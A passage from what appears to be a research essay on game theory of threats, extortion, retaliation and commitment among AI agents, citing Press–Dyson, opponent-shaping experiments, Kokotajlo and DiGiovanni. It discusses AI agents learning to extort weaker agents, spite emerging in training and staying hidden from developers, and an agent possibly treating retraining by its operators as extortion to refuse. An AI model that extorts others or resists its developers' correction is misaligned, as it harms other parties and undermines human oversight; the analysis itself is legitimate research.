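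Refusal can also redirect threats to other targets. When Argentina's government refused concessions, guerrillas began to kidnap company executives instead, and their ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The refuser benefits when a threatener moves on, so refusal may be useful to an AI agent even if it doesn't reduce extortion overall.

*Rethinking U.S. Hostage Policy in Gaza and Beyond* (Noronha, 2024) argues that American concessions have made hostage-taking worse. It reports a 175 per cent rise in a decade in incidents of hostile governments and terror groups taking Americans hostage. The rise alone doesn't show that concessions caused it, since wars and relations with hostile governments also changed.

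Jenkins concludes that kidnapping declines most where the authorities catch the kidnappers and destroy their organisations. Italy and Colombia banned ransom payments for a time, with little apparent effect. In the United States, families routinely pay, but ordinary criminals seldom kidnap for ransom because kidnappers are likely to go to prison.

### Whether refusal is more useful than retaliation

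That finding suggests that refusal is a poor substitute for the power to punish. It is weaker evidence for a special disposition to retaliate, because imprisoning a kidnapper also stops him from kidnapping again.

More agents can refuse than can retaliate, since even an agent too weak to hurt anybody can refuse a demand. But refusal protects only what a threatener can't get without the agent's cooperation, such as a password, a payment or future work. In the original seizure game, refusal is useless because the rival takes the servers without asking.

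A refuser's mistakes are less dangerous than a retaliator's. If it mistakes an honest offer for extortion, both sides lose a deal, but it hasn't sabotaged an innocent party that might hit back. Its operators also have less cause for alarm, unless it treats their own instructions as extortion. An agent might see "do this or we will retrain you" as a threat to its goals. That would usually be wrong by the baseline used here, because the agent would not exist without its developers, but the agent might choose another baseline.

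The case that refusing threats is useful for most goals is therefore stronger than the case for retaliation, at least among agents that others try to extort. The case is weaker for refusing every demand. If a rival demands 1 unit and threatens to destroy 12, refusal has to prevent about 92 per cent of such threats before it works better than complying. A sensible agent that can't count on deterring that many would comply, and a rival that knows this will back small demands with large threats.

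## Using credible punishment to extort

An agent that has convinced others it will punish them could use that credibility to demand their servers as well as to protect its own. In the version of the seizure game that includes a demand, the target complies if it believes the threat and has no policy of refusing. Credibility is then worth 4 units to the extortionist, the same as it was to the agent defending its servers.

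Whether a disposition to punish can support extortion as well as deterrence depends on what triggers the punishment. A program that sabotages rivals for seizing resources needs only a small change to sabotage them for missing a payment. A preference can be too narrow for extortion. An aversion to unpunished seizures gives an agent no reason to harm a target that refuses a demand, although a desire to punish anyone who defies it would.

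With these payoffs, extortion also requires a stronger commitment. Retaliating leaves the defender 3 units worse off than letting the seizure pass, while carrying out a threat leaves the extortionist 5 units worse off than walking away with 0. If the extortionist always carries out its threats and a share *y* of its targets pay, it averages 4*y* − 5(1 − *y*), or 9*y* − 5. To profit, it needs more than about 56 per cent of its targets to pay, whereas the defender only had to deter about 43 per cent of would-be thieves.

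### Why compellence is harder

Schelling observed that compellence needs a deadline and a definite demand, and usually requires the threatener to act first. He also saw that a threat gives its target a choice only if the target believes that complying will spare it. Deterrent threats build this belief over time, as a rival stays away and comes to no harm. An extortionist has to convince its target before the target complies, and the target may reasonably suspect that the extortionist will later demand more.

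Suppose a target loses 4 units each time it gives in to a demand, and then faces another demand with probability *s*. Refusing once would lose it 7 units but end the demands. A target with enough servers to keep giving in would lose a total of 4/(1 − *s*) on average, which is less than 7 only if *s* is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. An extortionist known to return more often than that would get nothing, even from a target that fully believed its threat.

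A rival that hands over its servers after a threat has plainly submitted, and other extortionists may notice, whereas one that stays away from someone else's servers can maintain that it never wanted them. Sometimes the punishment would also destroy what the threatener wants. Schelling mentions a film in which a pirate puts a knife to a captive's throat to learn where some money is hidden, until his mate points out that the captive can't reveal the location if he is dead.

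Gradual pressure avoids some of these problems. In June 1945, French troops were occupying part of northern Italy against Allied plans, and France had announced that it would treat any attempt to dislodge them as hostile. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The threat worked because the army depended on those supplies. Withholding supplies does little harm on the first day and can stop as soon as the target complies. An AI agent that provided a service others relied on could pressure them in the same way, even if it had no desire for revenge.

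Schelling also warned that deterrence and compellence can be hard to tell apart once a fight has started. Two agents that deal with each other constantly may always be in this position, each using the same punishments both to protect its share and to increase it.

### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of such a relationship. In its most common version, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Game theorists generally assumed that no simple strategy could force an unfair share on the other player. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved them wrong. They showed that a player who remembers only the previous round can ensure that, over a long game,

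own score − 1 = χ × (opponent's score − 1)

whatever the opponent does. Each player would average 1 if both always defected, so the equation compares their gains over mutual defection. The number χ is the extortion factor. With χ = 3, the extortioner gains three times as much as its opponent.

One strategy that achieves this works as follows:

| Last round | Extortioner's gain minus three times the opponent's | That number divided by 26 | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next |
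|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | −4/26 | 22/26 (85%) |
| Only the opponent defected | −1 − 12 = −13 | −13/26 | 13/26 (50%) |
| Only the extortioner defected | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 (27%) |
| Both defected | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the third column plus 1 if the extortioner has just cooperated, or plus 0 if it has just defected, so the third column is the expected change in the extortioner's cooperation from one round to the next. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because its rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. The second column must then average zero too, so the extortioner's gain is three times its opponent's. Press and Dyson proved this with determinants and called such strategies "zero-determinant". *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a more elementary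 proof, similar to the one above.

Against an opponent that always cooperates, this extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. It gets 3 in those rounds and 5 in the other four, an average of about 3.73 per round. Its opponent gets 3 in seven rounds and nothing in four, an average of about 1.91. Compared with mutual defection, the extortioner gains about 2.73 per round and its opponent gains about 0.91.

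The opponent accepts this because cooperating less would lower its own score. If it cooperated at random half the time, it would average 1.52 and the extortioner 2.56. If it never cooperated, both would end up with 1. An opponent that only tries to raise its own score will therefore tend towards full cooperation. Press and Dyson simulated this with χ = 5 and an opponent that adjusted its strategy in small steps. In all ten runs they plotted, the opponent ended up cooperating fully, for scores of 3.94 and 1.59, though they didn't prove that this always happens. Raising χ brings diminishing returns, as the extortioner's best score approaches 4.33 while the opponent's falls towards 1, leaving the opponent almost no reason to cooperate.

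Neither a longer memory nor quick changes of strategy help the opponent. But an opponent that realises the extortioner might change its own strategy in response can defect, giving up 0.91 a round to deprive the extortioner of 2.73, in the hope that the extortioner will settle for less. If the extortioner has fixed its strategy and, in Press and Dyson's phrase, "gone to lunch", defecting won't get the opponent a better deal.

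Press and Dyson use "extortion" more loosely than it was defined earlier. If the opponent would have had 1 without the extortioner, it is better off with 1.91, so it is more like someone whose partner insists on $80 out of $100. But in the seizure game, the target would have kept 10 units if the extortionist had not been there. The theorem shows that a player can use conditional punishment to get most of a joint gain, but not that taking what others already have would be equally profitable.

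### What happens when extortion spreads

Extortioners do badly against each other. If two players both use χ = 3, each one's gain has to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. They end up defecting and average a payoff of 1. Others tend to copy a successful strategy, so successful extortioners increasingly meet other extortioners.

Suppose a large population contains only χ = 3 extortioners and players that always cooperate. With the scores above, the two types do equally well when about 44 per cent of the population are extortioners. Everyone then averages about 2.5, compared with 3 if they all cooperated. Hilbe and colleagues analysed a slightly simpler version of the game and found that other strategies can invade a mixture like this. These include tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, and win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates only if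 both players made the same move in the last round.

In their simulations, players copied those with higher scores and occasionally tried something new. Extortion did well only in populations of up to about ten players, where outscoring one's neighbours matters more than getting a high score, and an extortioner never scores lower than its opponent. In larger populations, extortioners were never the most common type, but they helped cooperation get started. They score as well as defectors in a population of defectors, so they can become common there by chance, and the cooperative strategy win-stay, lose-shift can then replace them.

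Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied generous zero-determinant strategies, the opposite of extortionate ones. A generous player accepts a larger share of the loss when scores fall below those of full cooperation. In a large population, selection does not favour replacing a generous strategy with any other, provided the generous player loses less than about twice as much as its opponent. Simulated populations of 100 that started with extortionate strategies moved to generous ones. When the simulations allowed every strategy that depends only on the previous round, selection favoured generous strategies in all but very small populations.

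These generous players still punish defection, but only mildly. This is evidence for limited defensive retaliation and against the idea that a large group of similar agents would settle on extortion.

However, the result depends on the details of the game. In a later analysis by Stewart and Plotkin, reported in *Game theory analysis shows how evolution favors cooperation's collapse* (2014), selfish strategies could do better once the game was more flexible. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well in all of them.

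Extortion can also last when the two sides belong to separate populations, so that extortioners never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the microbes living inside them. Neither could extort the other when both evolved at the same speed. When the microbes evolved faster, they did better for a while, but the hosts eventually became extortioners and took more than 90 per cent of the gains. The slower side wins because the faster side adapts to it. The slower side is also less likely to switch from extortion to constant defection, which would gain more against the cooperators that extortion has created.

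An AI model whose weights stay the same for months could be in the hosts' position when it deals with people or programs that adjust to it every day. If so, learning quickly would be a disadvantage in bargaining, at least against an agent that didn't learn.

### Agents that learn to extort

Press and Dyson worked out their strategies with algebra, but AI agents have since learned similar ones by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, an agent plays many games and gradually changes its behaviour to get more reward. The usual methods treat other players as a fixed part of the environment. Two agents that learn this way usually end up defecting in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because neither accounts for how its moves affect what the other learns.

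In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). A LOLA agent estimates how its opponent will update strategy after they play, and chooses its own strategy accordingly. In 2022, Chris Lu and colleagues introduced Model-Free Opponent Shaping, which doesn't need an explicit model of the opponent. The agent plays a long series of games while its opponent learns, and discovers from experience how to influence that learning. Researchers call both methods "opponent shaping". *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a survey of surprising behaviour in AI systems, describes the results as a spontaneous rediscovery of strategies from game theory.

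LOLA agents often learned to cooperate with each other, but for some years it was unclear why agents trying to manipulate each other would do so. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. Naive learners ignore that others are learning, while learning-aware agents try to influence how others learn. Against naive learners, learning-aware agents developed extortion strategies like those of Press and Dyson, even if they started out always defecting. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both became cooperative.

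However, learning-aware agents that trained only with each other never escaped mutual defection. They also had to train with naive learners. Playing naive learners taught them that they could influence others, which moved them from defection towards extortion. Playing each other then moved them from extortion towards cooperation.

Two details of this work make the result less reassuring. First, extortion doesn't always turn into cooperation, even between equals. LOLA agents that looked only a few learning steps ahead cooperated, but those that looked many steps ahead kept trying to extort each other and got low scores. Second, the agents that learned to cooperate with each other still extorted naive learners. They inferred which kind of player they were facing from how it played, without being told.

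### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, most of them at Google, found that a much simpler set-up could produce the same pattern (*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, February 2026). Their learning agents were small neural networks that took the full history of the game so far as input. Each game lasted 100 rounds. In each round, both players got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1.

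Each learning agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy, without being told what it was playing against. Each fixed strategy consisted of five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible result of the previous round. Weis and colleagues trained agents with A2C, a standard form of reinforcement learning, and with a method they call Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), in which an agent learns to predict how games unfold and chooses moves by simulating the next 15 rounds. With both methods, learning agents came to cooperate with each other in the mixed pool.

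Weis and colleagues then removed parts of the set-up to see which ones mattered. The learning agents ended up defecting when they played only each other. They also defected when they played the mixed pool but knew from the start whether their opponent was another learner or a fixed strategy, and knew the probabilities of any fixed strategy. Agents with this information did not need to work out during a game how to respond. Weis and colleagues conclude that cooperation depends on agents adapting within a game, because otherwise their opponents cannot influence them.

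To test this explanation, they reproduced the process in steps with PPI agents:

1. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to work out what it was facing and settle on the best reply within a single game.
2. The researchers froze this agent, so that it could still adapt during a game but its network no longer changed. A new agent trained against it learned to extort it, by exploiting the way it adapted.
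3. Two agents that had learned to extort in this way then trained against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during games, and further training reinforced the change until they cooperated.

In the mixed pool, the fixed strategies give each agent a reason to keep adapting. Adapting makes the agent vulnerable to extortion, and the agents' attempts to extort each other lead to cooperation. Partway through training, agents tried to extort their opponents early in a game and cooperated more later.

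The results with A2C were less stable. Two A2C extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later went back to defecting. The A2C extortioner earned about 1.25 a round from its frozen victim, more than the 1 it would have earned from steady mutual cooperation. The PPI extortioner earned only about 0.9, which was more than its victim earned but slightly less than it would have earned from stable cooperation. Extortion can therefore be the best available response to a particular opponent without being especially profitable.

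The agents in the mixed pool also defected often against fixed strategies that, unlike tit for tat, didn't respond in kind. They held back only when defection had consequences. An agent that never punished anyone would have done badly among them, which is some evidence that learning agents benefit from a disposition to retaliate in defence.

Weis and colleagues suggest that large language models might learn to cooperate in the same way, since they train on very varied material and already adapt to what they read. But language models don't necessarily consider how they influence others. In reasoning examples from *SODE* (2026), Qwen3 estimates how often its opponent cooperates, calculates that defecting will score more in the next round, and defects without considering how this will affect later rounds. An agent that always reasoned like this could not extort anyone, because it would never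 give its opponent a reason to cooperate. Nobody could extort it either, but it would spend most of its games in mutual defection.

Together, the experiments suggest that extortion pays against agents that adapt to their opponents and tends to disappear between equally capable agents that influence each other. They don't show that agents stop extorting as they become more capable. Companies, people and AI systems differ in how fast they learn and how far ahead they look, so a capable agent might cooperate with its equals and keep extorting less capable ones.

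### What a game with two actions leaves out

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player punishes by defecting, which also scores higher in that round than cooperating, so its threat to defect is easy to believe. An extortionist in the seizure game has to lose 5 units to carry out its threat, and the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments don't test whether an agent would learn to accept that loss. They show that agents can learn to exploit how others respond to incentives, which doesn't require a retaliatory disposition.

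Because the players have only two actions, defection also has to serve as retaliation, refusal and a means of extortion. Researchers can tell these apart only by the pattern of moves and scores. The players can't specify a demand, set a deadline or promise to stop, so Schelling's problems of assurance and of how much to demand hardly arise. They also can't leave, hide their resources or appeal to an owner. They have 100 rounds to learn how the other responds, while someone who receives a single ruinous demand has no chance to learn from experience.

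Meulemans and colleagues also tried a richer game, CleanUp-lite, in which two players collect apples that grow faster when a nearby river is clean. Each would rather pick apples while the other cleans. A player can also "zap" the other, which stops it from picking or cleaning for a while. Learning-aware agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning and to zap less. When learning-aware agents trained with each other as well as with naive learners, they divided the cleaning more fairly and zapped each other less than agents trained by older methods. This suggests that the pattern isn't limited to games with two actions. But a zapped player soon recovers, so a failed attempt at extortion in CleanUp-lite does far less damage than sabotaging a rival's servers would.

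## Conflict when many agents commit to punish

Learning agents can drop a strategy that stops working, as the extortioners in these experiments did when they met each other, but agents that have bound themselves to punish can't. If a disposition to punish is convergent, most of an agent's rivals will have it too, so it has to remain useful even against rivals that share it.

### Fighting over a prize

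Biologists devised the Hawk–Dove game to study fights between animals. Two agents compete for a prize worth 4 units. A Hawk always fights for it, while a Dove shares it with another Dove and retreats from a Hawk. When two Hawks fight, the winner takes the prize and the loser suffers damage of 10, so each averages (4 − 10)/2 = −3.

| | Payoff against a Hawk | Payoff against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 |
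| Dove | 0 | 2 |

A Hawk among Doves gets 4 every time, so Hawks multiply. They stop spreading when they make up 40 per cent of the population, because Hawks and Doves then both average 1.2. If everyone were a Dove, the average would be 2.

The same is true when aggression is visible. Suppose some agents bind themselves to fight and can prove it, while the rest stay flexible. Flexible agents will retreat from committed ones and share with each other, as Doves do. Committing to fight is therefore advantageous only while fewer than 40 per cent of agents have done it.

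The result is different if one agent already holds the prize when the other arrives. Suppose every agent fights for what it holds and retreats from what others hold, a strategy the biologist John Maynard Smith called "Bourgeois". If each agent is the holder half the time, everyone averages 2 and nobody fights. A Hawk that joined this population would average 0.5 (4 as the holder and −3 as the intruder), and a Dove would average 1 (2 as the holder and 0 as the intruder). Both do worse than the agents already there, so the arrangement is stable.

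All agents can therefore retaliate defensively, provided that they agree about who holds what, but they can't all commit to fight for everything, because that commitment relies on others giving way. Self-interest alone doesn't determine which convention agents follow, though. In this model, a rule that holders always give way to newcomers would be just as stable, so agents from separate populations could follow opposite rules when they meet.

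### When ownership is in dispute

AI agents could easily disagree about who holds something. One agent might rent a server on which another has stored its work, or two might both claim a dataset they built together. Suppose both agents believe they are the holder in a share *d* of encounters. They then fight, for an average payoff of −3 each, so the population's average falls to 2 − 5*d*. If this happens in 10 per cent of encounters, the average is 1.5. At 16 per cent, it is 1.2, no better than in the mixture of Hawks and Doves.

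Agents might keep defending their claims beyond that point. An agent that believes it is the holder doesn't know whether the other agent believes the same. It does better by fighting than by offering to share as long as the chance of a rival claim is below 40 per cent, and the chance stays below that level until disputes make up 25 per cent of all encounters. When disputes make up between 16 and 25 per cent of encounters, each agent gains by defending its claims, although all of them would be better off in the mixture of Hawks and Doves.

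Disputes are also likely to last longer than simple thefts. In the seizure game, a rival that knows it has stolen something may accept its punishment, but one that thinks it has only taken back its own servers will see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack. If it retaliates on the same terms, giving up 3 units to make the agent lose 9, the agent's payoff falls from 3 to −6 and the rival's from −5 to −8. If the agent then retaliates again, their payoffs fall to −9 and −17. Both agents have only a defensive disposition, and each would have done better to give up the servers.

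### The race to commit first

An agent that can make binding commitments has a reason to make them before its rivals do. As Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, agents that care only about consequences can get caught in a race to commit as soon as possible, sometimes with disastrous results.

Kokotajlo calls such agents "consequentialists" and describes them as both bullies and cowards. They bully anyone who might give in to a threat and won't retaliate. They are cowards because they adapt to whatever incentives others have created, even if those incentives came from past wrongdoing, so they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. An agent that commits early can exploit the cowardice of those that commit later. In Chicken, for example, it throws out its steering wheel, leaving the other driver to swerve.

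How "early" a commitment is here depends on how much the agent has learned about others' commitments when it makes its own, not necessarily on clock time. Becoming updateless also counts as entering the race, since an updateless agent in effect makes many commitments at once.

Miller and colleagues' example of two agents dividing $100 illustrates the danger. One agent that can't bear to receive less than $80 will probably get it, but as Miller and colleagues point out, two such agents get nothing. How often this happens depends on how tempting it is to commit. Suppose each agent either commits without knowing what the other has done, or waits. An agent that waits accepts whatever a committed agent leaves, and two agents that wait split the money evenly. Commitment should spread through a population until it earns no more than waiting:

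| Demand by those who commit | Share of agents that commit | Encounters in which both get nothing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 20% | 4% | $48 |
| $70 | 40% | 16% | $42 |
| $80 | 60% | 36% | $32 |
| $90 | 80% | 64% | $18 |

Larger demands lead to more commitment because they bring in more when they succeed, and because an agent that gives in to them keeps so little that it doesn't lose much by risking a conflict.

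One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee such collisions and make wiser commitments. Kokotajlo replies that others may commit while an agent is still thinking, so agents will weigh the benefit of thinking longer against the benefit of committing sooner. This pushes them to commit earlier than would otherwise be best, when they may be less wise than people in relevant ways. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to let a pot of money grow or to take most of it. Both gain if they wait, but each wants to take the money before the other does.

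Another objection is that threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that people can't simply edit themselves to seek revenge for life. An AI system might be able to do so by changing its code, and might more easily prove that it had. Some AI systems may also be harder to punish, and may care less about reputation because a single threat can be so destructive. People do also make brutal threats, especially where there is no authority to stop them.

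A third objection is that an agent foolish enough to rush into a commitment might also fall for other bad arguments for acting at once, and so never become dangerous. Kokotajlo's answer to this one is weaker. He hopes the objection is right but wouldn't count on it. He describes his claims as strong but weakly held, and says he isn't certain that the problem is big.

The argument depends on others being able to see commitments, because an agent gains nothing by hurrying to commit if its rivals can't tell that it has. The risk may be greatest when agents can verify commitments, but only after a delay. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If each takes a while to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

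### Two reasonable standards of fairness

Agents don't have to be greedy to make incompatible commitments. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that modify themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One considers it bullying when a rival demands more than the Nash bargaining solution would give it, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. When they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war.

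Economists use both the Nash solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to describe a fair division. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. The two solutions give the same division when the sides are alike, but can differ otherwise.

Suppose A and B divide a pie of size 1 and get nothing if they disagree. A receives a share *x*, worth *x* to A. B receives the remaining 1 − *x*, worth √(1 − *x*) to B, so B gets half of its possible benefit from a quarter of the pie.

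- Under the Nash solution, they maximise *x*√(1 − *x*). The maximum is at *x* = 2/3, so A gets 0.667 and B gets 0.333.
- Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each could gain at most 1, so they equalise their gains by setting *x* = √(1 − *x*). This gives A 0.618 and B 0.382.

If A insists on its Nash share and B insists on its Kalai–Smorodinsky share, their demands add up to 0.667 + 0.382 = 1.049. This exceeds the pie by only about 5 per cent, but if both have committed to punish any smaller share, they will lose the whole pie.

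If the agents swapped standards, A would demand 0.618 and B 0.333, leaving about 5 per cent of the pie unclaimed. They clash only when each holds the standard that favours it. This could happen by chance, but an agent that chooses its standard before committing to it also has a motive to pick the favourable one.

### Which causes of conflict remain for capable agents

If fighting leaves both sides worse off than some available deal, it needs an explanation. Clifton builds on James Fearon's account of why rational states go to war, and argues that, apart from a few implausible cases, rational agents fight such wars for one of three reasons:

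| Cause | Example | Effect of being able to prove facts and make binding commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Agents hide how strong or willing to fight they are | A country attacks because it underestimates its enemy's resolve | Can remove the cause |
| Agents can't commit to a peaceful settlement | Two countries would like to draw lots for a holy site, but the loser would fight anyway | Can remove the cause |
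| Agents fail to coordinate | Two agents bind themselves to incompatible demands | Doesn't remove the cause, and may make it worse |

The clash between fairness standards belongs in the last row. Even if A and B knew each other's strength and values perfectly and could sign any treaty, they could still have committed themselves before they met. Clifton points out that such commitments can be rational at the time they are made. An agent that is uncertain what others will demand may do best on average by accepting only a narrow range of settlements.

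Greater capability should help agents avoid wars that come from ignorance or mistrust, at least once they can inspect each other and make reliable commitments. But Clifton warns that partial improvements could do harm, because agents whose threats are slightly more credible may make more threats and carry more of them out. This weakens the case for convergence on firm commitments to punish, because the abilities that make such commitments possible also make them more likely to conflict.

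### How spite lowers the felt cost of fighting

The taxonomy assumes that both sides would prefer some deal to a fight. A spiteful agent has less reason to prefer a deal, because it values frustrating another agent's preferences for its own sake. An agent may be spiteful toward others in general, toward a particular group, or, if it is vengeful, toward those it believes have wronged it.

In the bargaining model used earlier, where war destroys a fifth of the resources, A and B each expect 0.4 from a war at even odds, which is 0.1 less than they would get from an even split. Now suppose each side also dislikes the other having resources, half as much as it likes having them itself. An even split is then worth 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 to each, and war is worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. War destroys as much as before, but each side's loss from it falls from 0.1 to 0.05.

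This much spite on both sides narrows the range of deals that both prefer to war. A's share has to be between about 0.467 and 0.533, whereas anything from 0.4 to 0.6 would work without spite. Smaller misjudgements can also cause a war. A difference of just over 8 percentage points between the two sides' estimates of A's chance of winning is enough to rule out every deal, compared with more than 25 points without spite.

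A purely spiteful agent acts only to minimise another's payoff, so no deal its victim would accept can satisfy it. Clifton thinks such extreme spite is unlikely. He also describes "unforgiving" agents, which would rather punish forever than accept any settlement but the one they prefer. Two such agents behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, though neither chose to make any.

The aversion to unpunished seizures discussed earlier has a similar weakness. If two agents with this aversion both believe they own the same servers, neither will accept less than their full return. An agent that adopts the aversion needs some way to resolve disputed claims, or it may end up in a fight it did not want.

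Training could produce spite without any agent choosing it. Macé and colleagues explain that if developers keep whichever agent scores highest against the others, an agent can improve its chances of being kept by lowering the others' scores. Agents could also learn vengefulness by imitating people who retaliate when it doesn't benefit them. Macé and colleagues cite a review that found people often take revenge in ways that make little sense as deterrence.

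Successful deterrence could also hide a dangerous disposition from developers. Suppose agents in training cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. No agent betrays another, so the punishment never happens and training never penalises the agents for its harshness. The agents may behave peacefully until they meet a stranger that makes a mistake. Macé and colleagues suggest selecting agents by their absolute scores, replacing zero-sum games in training, and searching for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour. They also accept that agents should sometimes punish uncooperative behaviour, so developers need a test to distinguish spite from sensible punishment.

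### Making unfair demands unprofitable

An agent that foresaw these dangers might want to protect its bargaining position without risking a ruinous fight each time. Yudkowsky has proposed a rule for agents with different standards of fairness, which Clifton cites as an example of more careful reasoning about commitments. Under this rule, the agent sometimes accepts an unfair offer, but with a probability low enough that the other side would have done better to make a fair one.

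Suppose an agent thinks an even split of $100 is fair, and its partner demands $80. If the agent accepts 60 per cent of the time, its partner averages $48. This is less than the $50 it could have had from an even split, so the partner has a reason to ask for less. The agent averages $12, less than the $20 it would get by always accepting, but both do better than two agents that always refuse.

The rule works well when standards differ only slightly. In the pie example, B thinks A deserves 0.618, but A demands 0.667. If B accepts 92 per cent of the time, A averages about 0.613, so it gains nothing by demanding more than B considers fair. The two lose the pie in 8 per cent of such encounters rather than all of them.

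The agent must still be able to bind itself to the rule, because once its partner has made an unfair offer, the agent does better by accepting than by rejecting. It also has to know what its partner would get if the deal failed. If the partner in the first example had another buyer and would receive $20 after a rejection, it would average $56 by demanding $80, and the rule would no longer discourage that demand. Finally, rejections achieve nothing against a partner that can't change its demand.

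### Commitments with conditions

Two agents whose demands clash would both like to withdraw their commitments. To allow for this, an agent could commit to demand 60 per cent of a resource but accept 40 per cent if it finds that its rival has made an incompatible demand. DiGiovanni points out that a rival that can see this exception loses nothing by demanding 60 per cent itself, since the agent will then settle for 40. Each agent may therefore prefer a commitment without exceptions, which puts both back in a race to commit first.

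More elaborate conditions may help. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) gives an example in which an agent, Alice, commits to a program that demands everything if it can prove that her counterpart Bob's program would eventually accept. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if they disagree. Such a program can respond to the other program's code, as in a program equilibrium. But two such programs can still clash if the agents chose them without knowing enough about each other.

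In this model, agents can also decide what to learn. Suppose Alice wants to adopt a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she has adopted it. Bob might commit to a high demand first, hoping that she will adapt to it. She can discourage this by refusing to find out what he has committed to until her own program is ready. But if Bob does the same, neither will know what the other has committed to when they commit. DiGiovanni therefore doesn't assume that such agents will reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each has correctly anticipated the other.

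Clifton suggests adding further layers of bargaining. If two commitments turn out to be incompatible, the agents try another procedure, and then another if that fails. Each agent still needs a reason not to increase its original demand, expecting that a later round will prevent conflict.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) asked whether players who delegate a game to representatives could change the representatives' instructions so that every player was guaranteed to do at least as well as under the original instructions. They called such changes "safe" because the players don't need to predict how their representatives will play.

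The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on worst-case risks from AI, devoted its April 2026 agenda to safe Pareto improvements. In one of the agenda's examples, agents that fail to reach a deal simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting a real one. In the bargaining model above, each side averages 0.4 from a real war and 0.5 if the loser of a simulated war hands over the resources.

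A safe Pareto improvement doesn't require the parties to agree on what is fair or to make smaller demands. DiGiovanni gives an example in which A and B negotiate over the values of a successor they will build together. A insists on half, while B demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Each could add a clause to its program: if the other has a similar clause and the demands still clash, both will attempt to take over without using any doomsday device. They still fight, but the result is better for both than destruction. If only one of them adds the clause, nothing changes.

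Agents might still refuse to settle a conflict by simulated war, most obviously because a less destructive conflict makes it safer to demand more. If a real war is worth 0.4 to A and a simulated one is worth 0.5, A would accept an offer of 0.45 to avoid the real war but not to avoid the simulated one. If both sides hold out for more, they may lose some of the peaceful deals they would otherwise have made, and one of them could end up worse off. Each will therefore want proof that the other is still bargaining as if the war would be real.

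It isn't settled exactly what agents need to prove. An agent might demand 60 per cent whether or not its counterpart takes part, even though it would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known from the start that the counterpart would refuse. DiGiovanni regards it as an open question whether that agent meets the condition. Agents also have to worry about how those who refuse to take part will treat them, and about which improvement to choose when several are available, because two agents that insist on different improvements face the original problem again.

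DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, described conditions under which each agent would prefer to take part. Each agent is then guaranteed to do at least as well as if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. In the version of the seizure game with a demand, the agent would get at least 6 and the rival at least 0, instead of 3 and −5. This would prevent mutual ruin, but an agent whose rival demands everything may still end up with nothing.

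The result relies on the strong assumptions that agents commit independently of each other, believe others won't punish them for taking part, and can verify how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances. DiGiovanni acknowledges that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. Finding an improvement may also be difficult. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) shows that deciding whether one exists can be computationally hard, although efficient methods are available in some cases.

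DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special encouragement, but that early systems or their developers might accidentally make this impossible. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a harmless new goal when no human is available. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes initial tests of whether current models would make commitments that rule out such improvements, but its staff had very limited capacity for the work.

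If DiGiovanni is right, capable agents may converge on limiting the damage from failed threats without necessarily giving up threats. A simulated war settles a dispute only because both sides would otherwise be prepared to fight a real one. The agents would still need a credible disposition to fight, though they would seldom have to act on it.

### Surrogate goals

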